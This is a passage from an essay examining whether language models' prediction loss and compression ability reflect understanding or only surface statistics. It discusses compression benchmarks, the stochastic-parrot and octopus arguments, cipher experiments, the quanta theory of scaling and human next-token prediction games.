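where qa is the question followed by the answer. Its answers would have exactly the same distribution as the person's, so the judge could do no better than guess. Real people differ from one another, but Mahoney thought this would only help the machine, because the judge would put small differences down to individual variation.

Mahoney's argument is valid for an ideal compressor, but he showed in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) that a machine can pass the Turing test without predicting text well, by always giving the most likely answer. Suppose people asked about the color of roses say "red" 60 percent of the time and "pink" 40 percent. A machine that always says "red" will seem normal in a single conversation, but it would be useless as a compressor because it gives "pink" a probability of zero. The argument also doesn't show how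 much ability comes with compression that is good but not ideal.

Mahoney collected some early evidence on that question by shuffling the text of two English novels, swapping letters within words, swapping words, or swapping phrases. If a compressor uses only the frequencies of letters, moving words around should barely affect it. Among the seven compressors he tested, the better ones made greater use of grammar and meaning, which the shuffling disrupted. But none was close to human prediction. The best needed 1.86 bits per character on *Alice in Wonderland*, while experiments with human guessers had put the entropy of English at no more than 1.3.

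### Branwen on what remains to be learned

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen argues that as a model improves, further reductions in its loss come mainly from text that takes reasoning to predict. The model first learns whatever lowers its loss most easily, such as common words, grammar and often-repeated facts. Once it has learned these, they can't lower the loss any further.

Branwen uses arithmetic to show how a network might switch from memorizing to a general method. In the space needed for a general method of addition, a network could probably memorize tens of thousands of sums, so memorizing works better at first. But there are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers and 8.1 billion ways to add two five-digit numbers. As more sums appear in the training data, memorizing them takes more space, while the general method takes no more than before. Branwen expects training to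 switch to the general method at some point, perhaps suddenly.

Addition suits this argument unusually well because one short rule covers every case. The web is also full of surnames, street addresses and specifications of old printers, which no such rule covers. A model can keep lowering its loss by memorizing rarer and rarer facts like these, so it's not clear that most of the remaining loss comes from poor reasoning rather than missing facts. The only way to find out is to measure how much each contributes.

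Even if Branwen is right about the order, reasoning could come very late. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, an essay on LessWrong, considers the possibility that most of the abilities people associate with general intelligence are "locked away in the very last tiny sliver of loss" above the entropy of text. The difference could be so small that researchers would need far larger test sets to detect it. If Sutskever's novel is 130,000 tokens long, for example, saving all 3 bits on the culprit's name lowers the average loss by only about 0.00002 bits per token. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* argues that small reductions in loss could be disproportionately valuable, since the last few tokens a model gets wrong may decide whether it solves a hard problem. Both can be true, so average loss is a poor guide to when reasoning will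 appear.

### Language models as general compressors

Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested how well language models compress data unlike their training text. They prepared one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small grayscale patches of photographs and recorded English speech. The largest model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and had trained on text from the web and books. They combined each language model with arithmetic coding and compared it with ordinary compression programs, including PNG, designed for images, and FLAC, designed for audio. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, not counting the size of the model.

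| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla lower figures, 43.4 percent for images and 16.4 percent for speech. It beats the other programs either way.)

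The small transformer, with 3.2 million parameters, more than doubled the size of the images and speech. Chinchilla shrank both, although it could process only 2,048 bytes at a time and the ordinary programs could use the whole file. Chinchilla's parameters didn't change during the test, so it must have picked up the regularities of each sample as it processed it. This is evidence of a general ability to find patterns, which matters if intelligence is defined as competence at unfamiliar tasks, but it's much weaker evidence of understanding. Neighboring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and PNG uses this to compress a photograph without representing what it shows. The Wikipedia result is also hard to interpret, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so it may have memorized some of the test text.

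Counting the size of the model reverses the result. Chinchilla takes up about 140 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed Wikipedia file together are about 140 times as large as the original. The Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, counts the size of the decompression program because an entrant could otherwise hide the whole text inside it. In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, Branwen objects that this rule shuts out modern AI. A model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte would need about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size. He would rather have models predict future edits to Wikipedia, which nobody can memorize because they don't exist yet. This would also test Sutskever's claim better, because a model would have to anticipate which facts are about to become outdated.

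### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, asked whether language models that compress text better also do better on tests. They compared 31 publicly available models from different developers on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. They measured compression in bits per character on matching text for each area (web pages, Python code and mathematics papers), using about 100 million characters or more per area. The text was recent, so the models were unlikely to have seen it, and every model had the same amount of context.

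The correlation between average benchmark score and bits per character was −0.93, negative because better compressors use fewer bits. A straight line predicted the average scores with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Within each area, the correlation was about −0.95. Models with unusual architectures fell close to the same line.

The correlation between compression and test scores was significantly weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. If compression measured a single general ability, the choice of text should matter less. The researchers also left Alibaba's three Qwen models out of the mathematics calculation because these models appeared to have trained on benchmark questions and scored higher than their compression predicted. Excluding them was reasonable, but their scores show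 that a developer can raise test results without a matching improvement in compression. Huang and colleagues note that their findings cover only well-trained base models and fairly short contexts.

A correlation this strong is good evidence that loss on the right text predicts test scores, but it can't show that low loss requires understanding. Models with more parameters and training data tend to do better on both measures, whatever they have learned internally. Someone who thinks these models rely entirely on word statistics would also expect models with better statistics to answer more questions correctly.

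Researchers have since used compression to evaluate models and to choose training data, in studies listed in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026). *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions how far the linear relationship extends. It argues that code needs its own investigation because its strict syntax and formal abstractions make it very different from ordinary language. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) found that averaging a model's loss over tokens discards information that helps forecast its benchmark scores. The forecasts came from a network trained to use the model's earlier scores and its probabilities on individual tokens. Two models can have the same average loss even though one is better at predicting names and the other at predicting the steps of a proof.

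The philosophical paper *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defends a close link between compression and understanding but concedes that "compression alone underdetermines what is understood". It considers the objection that a program can make a zip file without understanding the text, and replies that even this program is sensitive to some structure, though only in the text. It argues that a stenographer and the astronomer Tycho Brahe both compress, but only Brahe's compression makes the heavens more intelligible, because it gives a different kind of predictive power. A language model could lower its loss by capturing the structure of the writing or of the world the writing describes, and we can't tell which from the size of the compressed file.

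## The case that surface statistics are enough

Some researchers think that language models lower their loss mainly by learning surface statistics, meaning which words tend to occur near which others. A predictor can use these patterns without representing what the words are about. In 1948, Claude Shannon produced imitation English by choosing each word according to how often it follows the previous word in real text. One of his samples begins "The head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Most neighboring words fit together, but the text has no clear meaning as a whole.

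Shannon was using an n-gram model with n = 2. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, using a ratio of counts from the training text:

P(w | context) = count(context followed by w) / count(context)

If "the food was" appears 200 times in the training text and "delicious" follows it 30 times, an n-gram model gives "delicious" a probability of 0.15. Proponents of the surface-statistics view argue that transformers such as GPT-4 do something similar, though not identical, with a longer context and more flexible rules, and that this is enough to explain their performance.

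### Text without meaning

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that no amount of text can teach a system what the text means. They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and treat it as a set of pairs. Each pair matches an expression with a communicative intent, something a speaker could use the expression to get across. Understanding an expression means working out the intent. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. The training data contains the expressions but not the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that a language model can't learn the pairs.

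Their main example is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus that can't see either island taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies very accurately from patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. When A explains how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B often said "Cool idea, great job!" after similar messages, so it sends that. A takes the reply as meaningful because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't help. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller tried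 the bear question on it.

In another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model trains on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub without seeing any program's inputs or outputs. Someone then asks it to run a program. They argue that it can't, because the text of a program doesn't include what happens when a computer runs it. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub contains unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn some meaning from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. That condition seems unnecessary, because the expected output is a token like any other, and a model that can work it out has a lower loss.

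The octopus argument combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about behavior. If meaning requires a link to speakers' intentions and the world, a model trained only on text may lack it however well it performs. Such a model could still have general intelligence in the sense of competence across many tasks, but the prediction, if correct, would at least partly rule that out. Bender and Koller expect a system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive Turing test, because people constantly talk about new things and the system would have to memorize infinitely many replies. This assumes that memorizing is the only alternative to understanding the world directly. Sutskever argued that a good enough predictor would instead model the causes of the text, and the octopus might have to do the same to predict B's replies about ropes.

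Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the web has a lot of text about bears and post-training adds feedback from people. Bender and Koller also leave room to reinterpret success. They discuss systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without example translations. They write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, it would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might also mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone could respond in the same way to success at almost any task.

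Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) took the same view in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mainly about the costs and risks of large models. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot", meaning "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine in its training data, without any reference to meaning. When people talk, they form a picture of each other's beliefs and intentions. Readers do the same with generated text, so they supply part of the coherence they find in it.

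Bender, Gebru and colleagues also wrote that generated text can't reflect any model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This doesn't follow, because a network could still build a model of the world to help it predict text, though the lack of a listener might explain why it has no intent to communicate. Experiments on BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that learned by filling in missing words, gave them better evidence. Bender and Koller describe one in which BERT scored surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Its score fell to chance after researchers added negated versions of the test items, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer. BERT had relied on surface cues, and later models could do the same on other tests of understanding.

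### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's replies make sense. The list would be enormous but finite. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each new sentence from the person, it repeats the search using everything typed so far. The machine could pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every reply in advance.

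He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but you can't tell from them whether he can play chess.

Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He didn't think that intelligent systems must work as humans do, and accepted that Martians with very different minds could be intelligent. He admitted that he couldn't say exactly what his machine lacked, beyond a certain "richness" of processing that might involve general principles of learning and problem solving. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disagrees with Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

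If Block is right, fluent conversation can't prove that a language model understands anything. But his example doesn't show that language models resemble his machine. One reason to think they don't is that his machine would have to store more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense and a conversation contains 100, there are 10^1500 possible conversations. Block replied that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, but a theory of how GPT-4 works has to describe a machine that could physically exist.

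### How far counting goes

A lookup table listing the next token for every possible context would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, possible contexts of 10 tokens. A training set of 10^13 tokens could fill at most one row in 10^34. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because nearly all the other rows are for gibberish that nobody will ever write. Even so, a model will often be given contexts that aren't in its training text, and it has to generalize from those that are. The disagreement is about what rule it uses to generalize.

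One simple way to predict a token is to find the longest run of tokens immediately before it that occurs anywhere in the training text, and count which tokens came next. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Infini-gram* with far more text than earlier n-gram models had used. An ordinary table of 5-grams for 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes, so they instead built a searchable index of the text, which can count a string of any length in milliseconds.

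"Infini-gram: Scaling Unbounded n-gram Language Models to a Trillion Tokens" tested its model on human-written documents. The 360 billion tokens of training text excluded documents that overlapped heavily with the test set. The model gave the correct token a probability above 0.5 in 47 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram model. When at least the last 15 tokens matched a passage in the training text, it was right more than 75 percent of the time. It was good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus" and common phrases, but poor at recalling facts, such as which name comes next.

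String matching alone can predict nearly half the tokens in ordinary documents, which strongly supports the surface-statistics position. But for at least half of the tokens, it could match no more than the last six tokens, because the last seven had never appeared together in the training text.

Accuracy also penalizes mistakes less severely than log loss does. The model gives zero probability to any continuation it hasn't seen in the matched context, so if that continuation appears, the loss is infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed the model's predictions with those of neural language models instead of calculating its perplexity alone. Mixing reduced perplexity by as much as 73 percent compared with the neural model alone, and it still helped when the neural model had 70 billion parameters. The improvement might mean that neural models do something other than match strings, or just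 that they match strings imperfectly.

Nguyen's *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) compared transformers with rules that predict the next token by counting what followed similar contexts. He trained the transformers on Wikipedia and on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each rule uses up to seven tokens of context, keeping some, ignoring others and treating others as wildcards that match any token. In one story, both the transformer and a rule predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to", although the next word was "climb". That rule counted what follows a period, any one token and then "loved to".

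For each prediction, Nguyen searched several hundred rules for the one whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. That rule's top choice agreed with the transformer's for 79 percent of tokens on TinyStories and 68 percent on Wikipedia. These figures overstate how well the rules predict the transformer's output, because he chose each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. A single rule that always used the longest match, up to seven tokens, agreed with the transformer only 56.7 percent of the time on TinyStories. The rules don't explain how the transformer determines which tokens matter in each context.

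Nguyen calls his rules descriptions rather than explanations. He thinks leading models obviously go well beyond them, since no such rule could write a rhyming poem about mathematics. He also found that transformers came to resemble the shorter rules early in training, then moved away from them toward longer ones. This fits Branwen's expectation that a model learns the easiest regularities first.

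There is some evidence that transformers don't work mainly by counting what follows what. According to *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024), a transformer can represent any n-gram model, but when the next-symbol probabilities are arbitrary, it learns them less well than plain counting does. If transformers worked mainly by counting, this should be one of the tasks they do best.

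Nguyen suggests that a large model might apply similar rules to categories of words instead of individual words. This is probably the most defensible version of the position, because such rules could cover contexts that never occurred in training. But the position becomes harder to distinguish from its rival as the categories become more abstract. To apply a rule to the category "person who doesn't yet know about the letter", for example, a model would have to keep track of what has happened in the story.

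### Traces of the training task

If a model relies on how probable a text is, that probability should affect its answers even when it is irrelevant to the task. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 did much better when the answer was a likely sentence. The table gives some of GPT-4's accuracy figures.

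| Task | What varied | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encode a shift cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |

GPT-4 also did better when the task was more common. Shifting each letter by 13 places is over 100 times more common on the web than shifting by 12, because people use the 13-letter shift to hide spoilers and jokes. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence encoded with a shift of 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

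That wrong answer is fluent, and its first four words match the correct answer's in length. GPT-4 seems to have decoded part of the message and filled in the rest with likely English. A predictor that combines weak evidence with prior probabilities would behave this way. Suppose its partial decoding favors the correct sentence over another by 10 to 1, but the other sentence is 1,000 times as probable as English text. The predictor will then rate the wrong sentence as 100 times more likely. If better decoding favors the correct sentence by 100,000 to 1, it will rate the correct one as 100 times more likely. People do something similar when they guess a smudged word from the rest of the sentence.

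A system with no decoding procedure would almost never recover an improbable sentence exactly, but GPT-4 did so 13 percent of the time, so the results don't show that it has only word statistics. McCoy and colleagues argue only that the training task leaves traces. They compare these traces to human back pain, which may result from walking upright with a spine that evolved for four legs.

A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. Unlike earlier models, it did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, but part of the gap between them returned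 when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word began with "i", o1 was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used many more tokens to form acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, although it got nearly all of both right.

Tests published in 2025 found similar weaknesses. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, GPT-4o, which doesn't have o1's training in long reasoning, decoded at most 36 percent of ordinary text exactly when the shift was 12. In one test with nonsense words and a shift of 3, it decoded "udnler coptzh" as "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should be "rakibo". GPT-4o had explained the procedure correctly but wrote an English word instead. In *CipherBank*, all the models tested made many errors when decoding names with two of the ciphers. Names are hard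 to guess from the rest of a message, so word statistics offer little help.

These accuracy figures are now out of date. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on short ciphers, and a model that can run code, which McCoy and colleagues suggested as a possible remedy, doesn't need to decode the letters itself. But a high score on the original tests wouldn't show that the bias had gone, because o1 could score close to 100 percent and still show the same bias on harder examples.

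### The objective and the mechanism

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues against the stochastic-parrot view by distinguishing a model's job from the way it does that job. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone working on a math problem isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use the same kind of brain to decide on celibacy. Similarly, a model trained to predict tokens doesn't have to work by looking up which token usually follows another.

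Alexander's example comes from Anthropic researchers who studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To do this, Claude has to track how many characters are already on the line and compare that number with the line's width. It represents both numbers as positions along twisted curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by, in effect, rotating one curve against the other. According to Alexander, a separate dimension for every possible count would take up too much of the network, and a single scale would be too imprecise.

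This is good evidence against the crudest version of the surface-statistics position, because Claude calculates the answer instead of recalling what usually comes next. However, line length is a fact about the page, not about what the text describes. Training to predict text also allows a model to use shallow rules, even if it doesn't force it to. The cipher results suggest that GPT-4 followed a real procedure but also strongly favored likely text.

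### What would count against the position

If "surface statistics" can mean any statistics of the training text, the position can't be wrong, because everything a base model learns comes from those statistics, including anything it learns about medicine or chess. To make the claim testable, its defenders have to specify in advance which statistics they mean.

Nguyen's rules are specific enough to test. A fair test would choose a rule from the context alone, without using the transformer's prediction, and use passages that have no long match in the training text. If the transformer still predicted these passages well and the rules did not, that family of rules couldn't explain its performance. If the rules agreed with the transformer nearly as often as they do now, the case that surface statistics are enough would be much stronger.

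Ciphers allow a similar test. Word statistics can't help a model decode random letters, so the position predicts that a model will do much worse on them than on English sentences. A model that decoded both equally well would be strong evidence against the position, provided that the cipher used an unusual shift, the model didn't run code, and the messages were long enough to cause some errors. Researchers could also turn Bender and Koller's Java example into an experiment by removing every unit test and printed output from the training code. A model that could still predict what new programs do would refute their claim. We would learn much less about ordinary language models from a failure, since the web contains many programs alongside their results.

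Researchers can also look inside a model, as they have in experiments on board games and maps. If a model contains a record of where the pieces are on the board, and changing that record changes its predicted moves to fit the new position, then the model is using a representation of what the text is about, even though it learned that representation from text alone.

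## How much of the training loss depends on hard predictions

Training rewards a skill according to how often it helps and how much it saves each time:

reduction in average loss = share of tokens where the skill helps × average bits saved on those tokens

Factoring shows that there is no limit to how hard predicting text can be, but it contributes almost nothing to the training loss. Suppose a training set of 10^13 tokens contains 100,000 products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. A model that could factor them would reduce its loss by about 500 bits per product, or 50 million bits in total. That averages to 0.000005 bits per token, out of a total loss of a few bits per token. The difference would be too small to notice when comparing two models.

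A skill that helps with many kinds of text reduces the loss far more. Tracking who "she" refers to might save only a tenth of a bit on one token in a hundred, but that averages 0.001 bits per token, 200 times as much as factoring saves. Arithmetic helps with invoices and sports reports as well as textbooks, and someone who knows chemistry can predict most pages about chemistry a little better. Following an argument also helps, because its conclusion usually depends on the earlier steps.

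The essay *Process vs. Product*, which argues that artificial general intelligence is not yet close, reports a Microsoft researcher's remark that reasoning comes up only once every twenty or thirty words. This figure is an impression, not a measurement. If it is roughly right, and reasoning reduces the loss by one bit each time, the average reduction is about 0.04 bits per word. That is thousands of times the reduction from factoring, but only one or two percent of the total loss.

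### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of training on this kind of accounting. They conjecture that predicting text breaks down into separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. Training adds the most useful ones first. They also assume that the frequency of use follows a power law, so that the k-th most used skill helps on a share of tokens

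p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

In the simplest version, each token depends on a single skill, and learning that skill lowers the average loss on its tokens from b to a. A network that has learned the n most used skills then has a loss of about

L_n ≈ a + C·n^−α

where C is a constant. Each new skill lowers the loss by less than the one before. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss also falls as a power law in the size of the network, which is roughly what researchers observe in practice.

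Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. Some subtasks appeared much more often than others. The networks learned each one suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the overall loss fell smoothly because it averaged over hundreds of these jumps.

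The theory fits real text less neatly. Losses were measured on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of public models of different sizes. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. The researchers suggest that several skills help with each of these tokens, but acknowledge that learning may simply be gradual. They also tried to find the skills by grouping tokens that would change a small model's parameters in similar ways. One group consisted of numbers that continued a sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this agreement only weakly supports the theory.

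Their prediction used an exponent α of 0.083, which implies that halving the removable loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points out that they fitted the exponent without allowing for loss that no amount of scaling removes. Allowing for it changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. With an exponent of 0.16, halving the removable loss would take only about 76 times as many skills, so we can't yet use the theory to work out how much remains to be learned.

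*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of sudden learning. The researchers tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A token's loss typically stayed high, dropped over a short stretch of training and then leveled off. The drop came at about the same time in runs with different random seeds. The researchers could reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell from the spread of these learning times alone. When they gave more weight to samples with many tokens the model was about to learn, the loss on held-out text fell 11 percent faster. However, they fitted each token's loss with a curve that has one main drop, which would hide smaller improvements before or after it.

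How early a model learns a skill depends on more than the skill's frequency. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the quanta theory for treating skills as independent when some build on others, a limitation that Michaud and colleagues also list. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), later research found that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), halving a skill's frequency doubles its learning time only under plain stochastic gradient descent, but many language models use Adam, a variant that rescales the updates. A model may therefore learn a rare skill earlier than the skill's frequency suggests, especially if it has already learned most of the skill's parts.

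### Where the loss sits

Michaud and colleagues found that the most common loss on a token for Pythia models was close to zero, but tokens with such a low loss added little to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, which the model gave a probability between about 3 percent and 0.1 percent. Some of these tokens are unpredictable, such as a name that a novelist has just made up, but a better reasoner could have predicted others.

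*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that the 2,500 most frequent words account for most of the overall loss. This is compatible with the Pythia result, because a common word can be hard to predict in a particular place, such as the start of a sentence. In one experiment, a larger vocabulary made a model worse at predicting the 20,000 rarest words, but its average loss fell because it got better at predicting common ones. A model's average loss can therefore fall while it gets worse at predicting the words that specialists use.

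### People at the same task

If most of the loss comes from small, scattered uncertainties, people might do badly at next-token prediction even though they write and reason well. Shlegeris and colleagues used two online games to measure how well people predict tokens. In the accuracy game, players read a random passage from the web one token at a time and guessed each next token. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3 scored 56 percent on the same data, and even a model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, was more accurate than every player.

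Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 percent. But five hours is little preparation for an unfamiliar task, and the players had never studied how the models divide text into tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell how much of the change was due to tokenization, since the filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

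Accuracy considers only the top guess, so the researchers ran a separate game to estimate human perplexity. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, but a person's probability for the correct token y can be worked out from ratios:

h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x) / h(y)]

The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. To avoid asking 50,000 questions per position, the researchers sampled likely alternatives from the smallest version of GPT-2 and corrected for the sampling. Players saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one from GPT-2, and estimated the probability that a particular candidate was real by choosing from 11 options between 1 and 99 percent. Fifty-four people took part, and those who finished a set of questions made 1,640 comparisons in total.

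People had a higher perplexity than the small GPT-2 models, but this result is less certain than the accuracy result. It covers only 120 contexts, and the method assumes that all players have the same probabilities in mind. The score also depends heavily on calibration. Someone who often says 1 percent when the right figure is 10 percent gets a bad score, even with a good sense of what comes next. Some players also found the scoring rule confusing. However, the method tends to underestimate the loss of any predictor that differs greatly from GPT-2, which works in people's favor. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that some people might beat small models with enough practice, but that even the best would probably lose to much larger ones.

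GPT-2 was better than people at predicting text, even though it wrote less coherent prose. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to assign probability to all the plausible ones, including bad prose, odd formatting and unfamiliar names. Suppose a person understands a text better than a small model and so saves 3 bits on one token in a hundred, but loses 0.3 bits on each of the others because of a poorer sense of word frequencies. Averaged over all tokens, the person gains 0.03 bits from understanding and loses about 0.3 bits from misjudging word frequencies.

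These experiments seem to show both that the task exceeds human ability, as Yudkowsky argued, and that it rewards much besides intelligence. The results support the no-ceiling claim with ordinary web text instead of factoring puzzles. But they also show that a model can match the human loss without anything close to human general ability. Someone who wants to infer intelligence from low loss needs to argue, as Branwen does, that the loss remaining at a much lower level is different in kind.

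### The constant in scaling laws

Scaling laws seem to offer a way to measure how much loss is left. A common version predicts the loss L of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Researchers fit the five constants E, A, B, α and β to the losses of models they have trained. The last two terms shrink as the model and its training set grow, but E stays the same. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) gives the standard interpretation, that E is the entropy of natural text.

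But E is only the value that a fitted curve appears to approach, so it also includes loss from computational difficulty that the sampled models haven't begun to reduce, such as the 500 bits on each factoring entry. It can also include loss that models are reducing slowly, because a part that shrank by 2 percent each time models grew tenfold would be almost impossible to distinguish from a constant.

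*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives an example of this from another kind of network, one that compresses and reconstructs the internal activity of a language model. A large enough autoencoder could reconstruct the activity perfectly, so the researchers expected no irreducible loss, but their formula fitted substantially better when it included a constant for irreducible loss. They suspected that part of the activity had so little structure that the networks improved on it very slowly. A fitted constant above zero therefore doesn't show that the data contain that much randomness.

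The constant also depends on which formula is fitted. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two scaling laws to models trained on code, and one gave a substantial irreducible loss while the other gave almost none. The entropy itself depends on how much text the model can see. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that looking further back can only lower it.

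In one set of tests by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, with context set to 512 bytes, the best public model was Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, which had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte. The extrapolated floor was 0.593, which suggests that more scaling would remove only about 7 percent of the loss if current trends continued. The floor may include predictions that are too hard for current models, so the result does not show that language models have learned 93 percent of what the web can teach.

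### Equal loss, unequal ability

Even if we knew the removable loss exactly, we couldn't infer from it what a model can do. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained networks on artificial text from sources whose true probabilities they could calculate, so they could check when a network was close to the lowest possible loss. The networks filled in missing tokens instead of predicting the next one. The researchers then tested the networks on classification tasks, such as identifying part of the hidden grammatical structure behind a sentence.

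Networks with almost the same, nearly optimal loss performed differently on these tasks. Larger networks did better than smaller ones, and accuracy kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped falling. The researchers also considered a lookup table that stored the true probabilities, much like Block's machine. Its loss would be optimal, but a simple classifier did worse with the table's probabilities than with the internal representations of trained networks. This suggests that gradient descent tends to find solutions that are more useful than the loss requires, at least on simplified text. The result also undermines any argument that infers general ability directly from perfect prediction.

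Ordinary language models show smaller differences of this kind. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a model with a loss of 2.621 did noticeably better after fine-tuning than one with a loss of 2.609. The two differed only in weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small. *SuperBPE* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that used longer tokens and outperformed a conventional model on many tasks despite a slightly higher loss per byte. It made fewer very bad predictions but had fewer easy tokens to bring down its average loss.

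Loss and ability can move in opposite directions. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that some models kept improving on tests after their loss on held-out text began to rise. This can happen because a multiple-choice test only requires the right answer to be more probable than the others. If its probability falls from 0.02 to 0.01 while that of the best wrong answer falls from 0.03 to 0.002, the loss on the right answer rises by 1 bit, but the model now chooses correctly. Loss can also fall while test scores barely improve or even drop. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), larger models had a lower loss on exam questions but answered hardly any more of them correctly. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a small Pythia model temporarily fell below chance on a test of choosing between two names while its loss on ordinary text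 kept falling.

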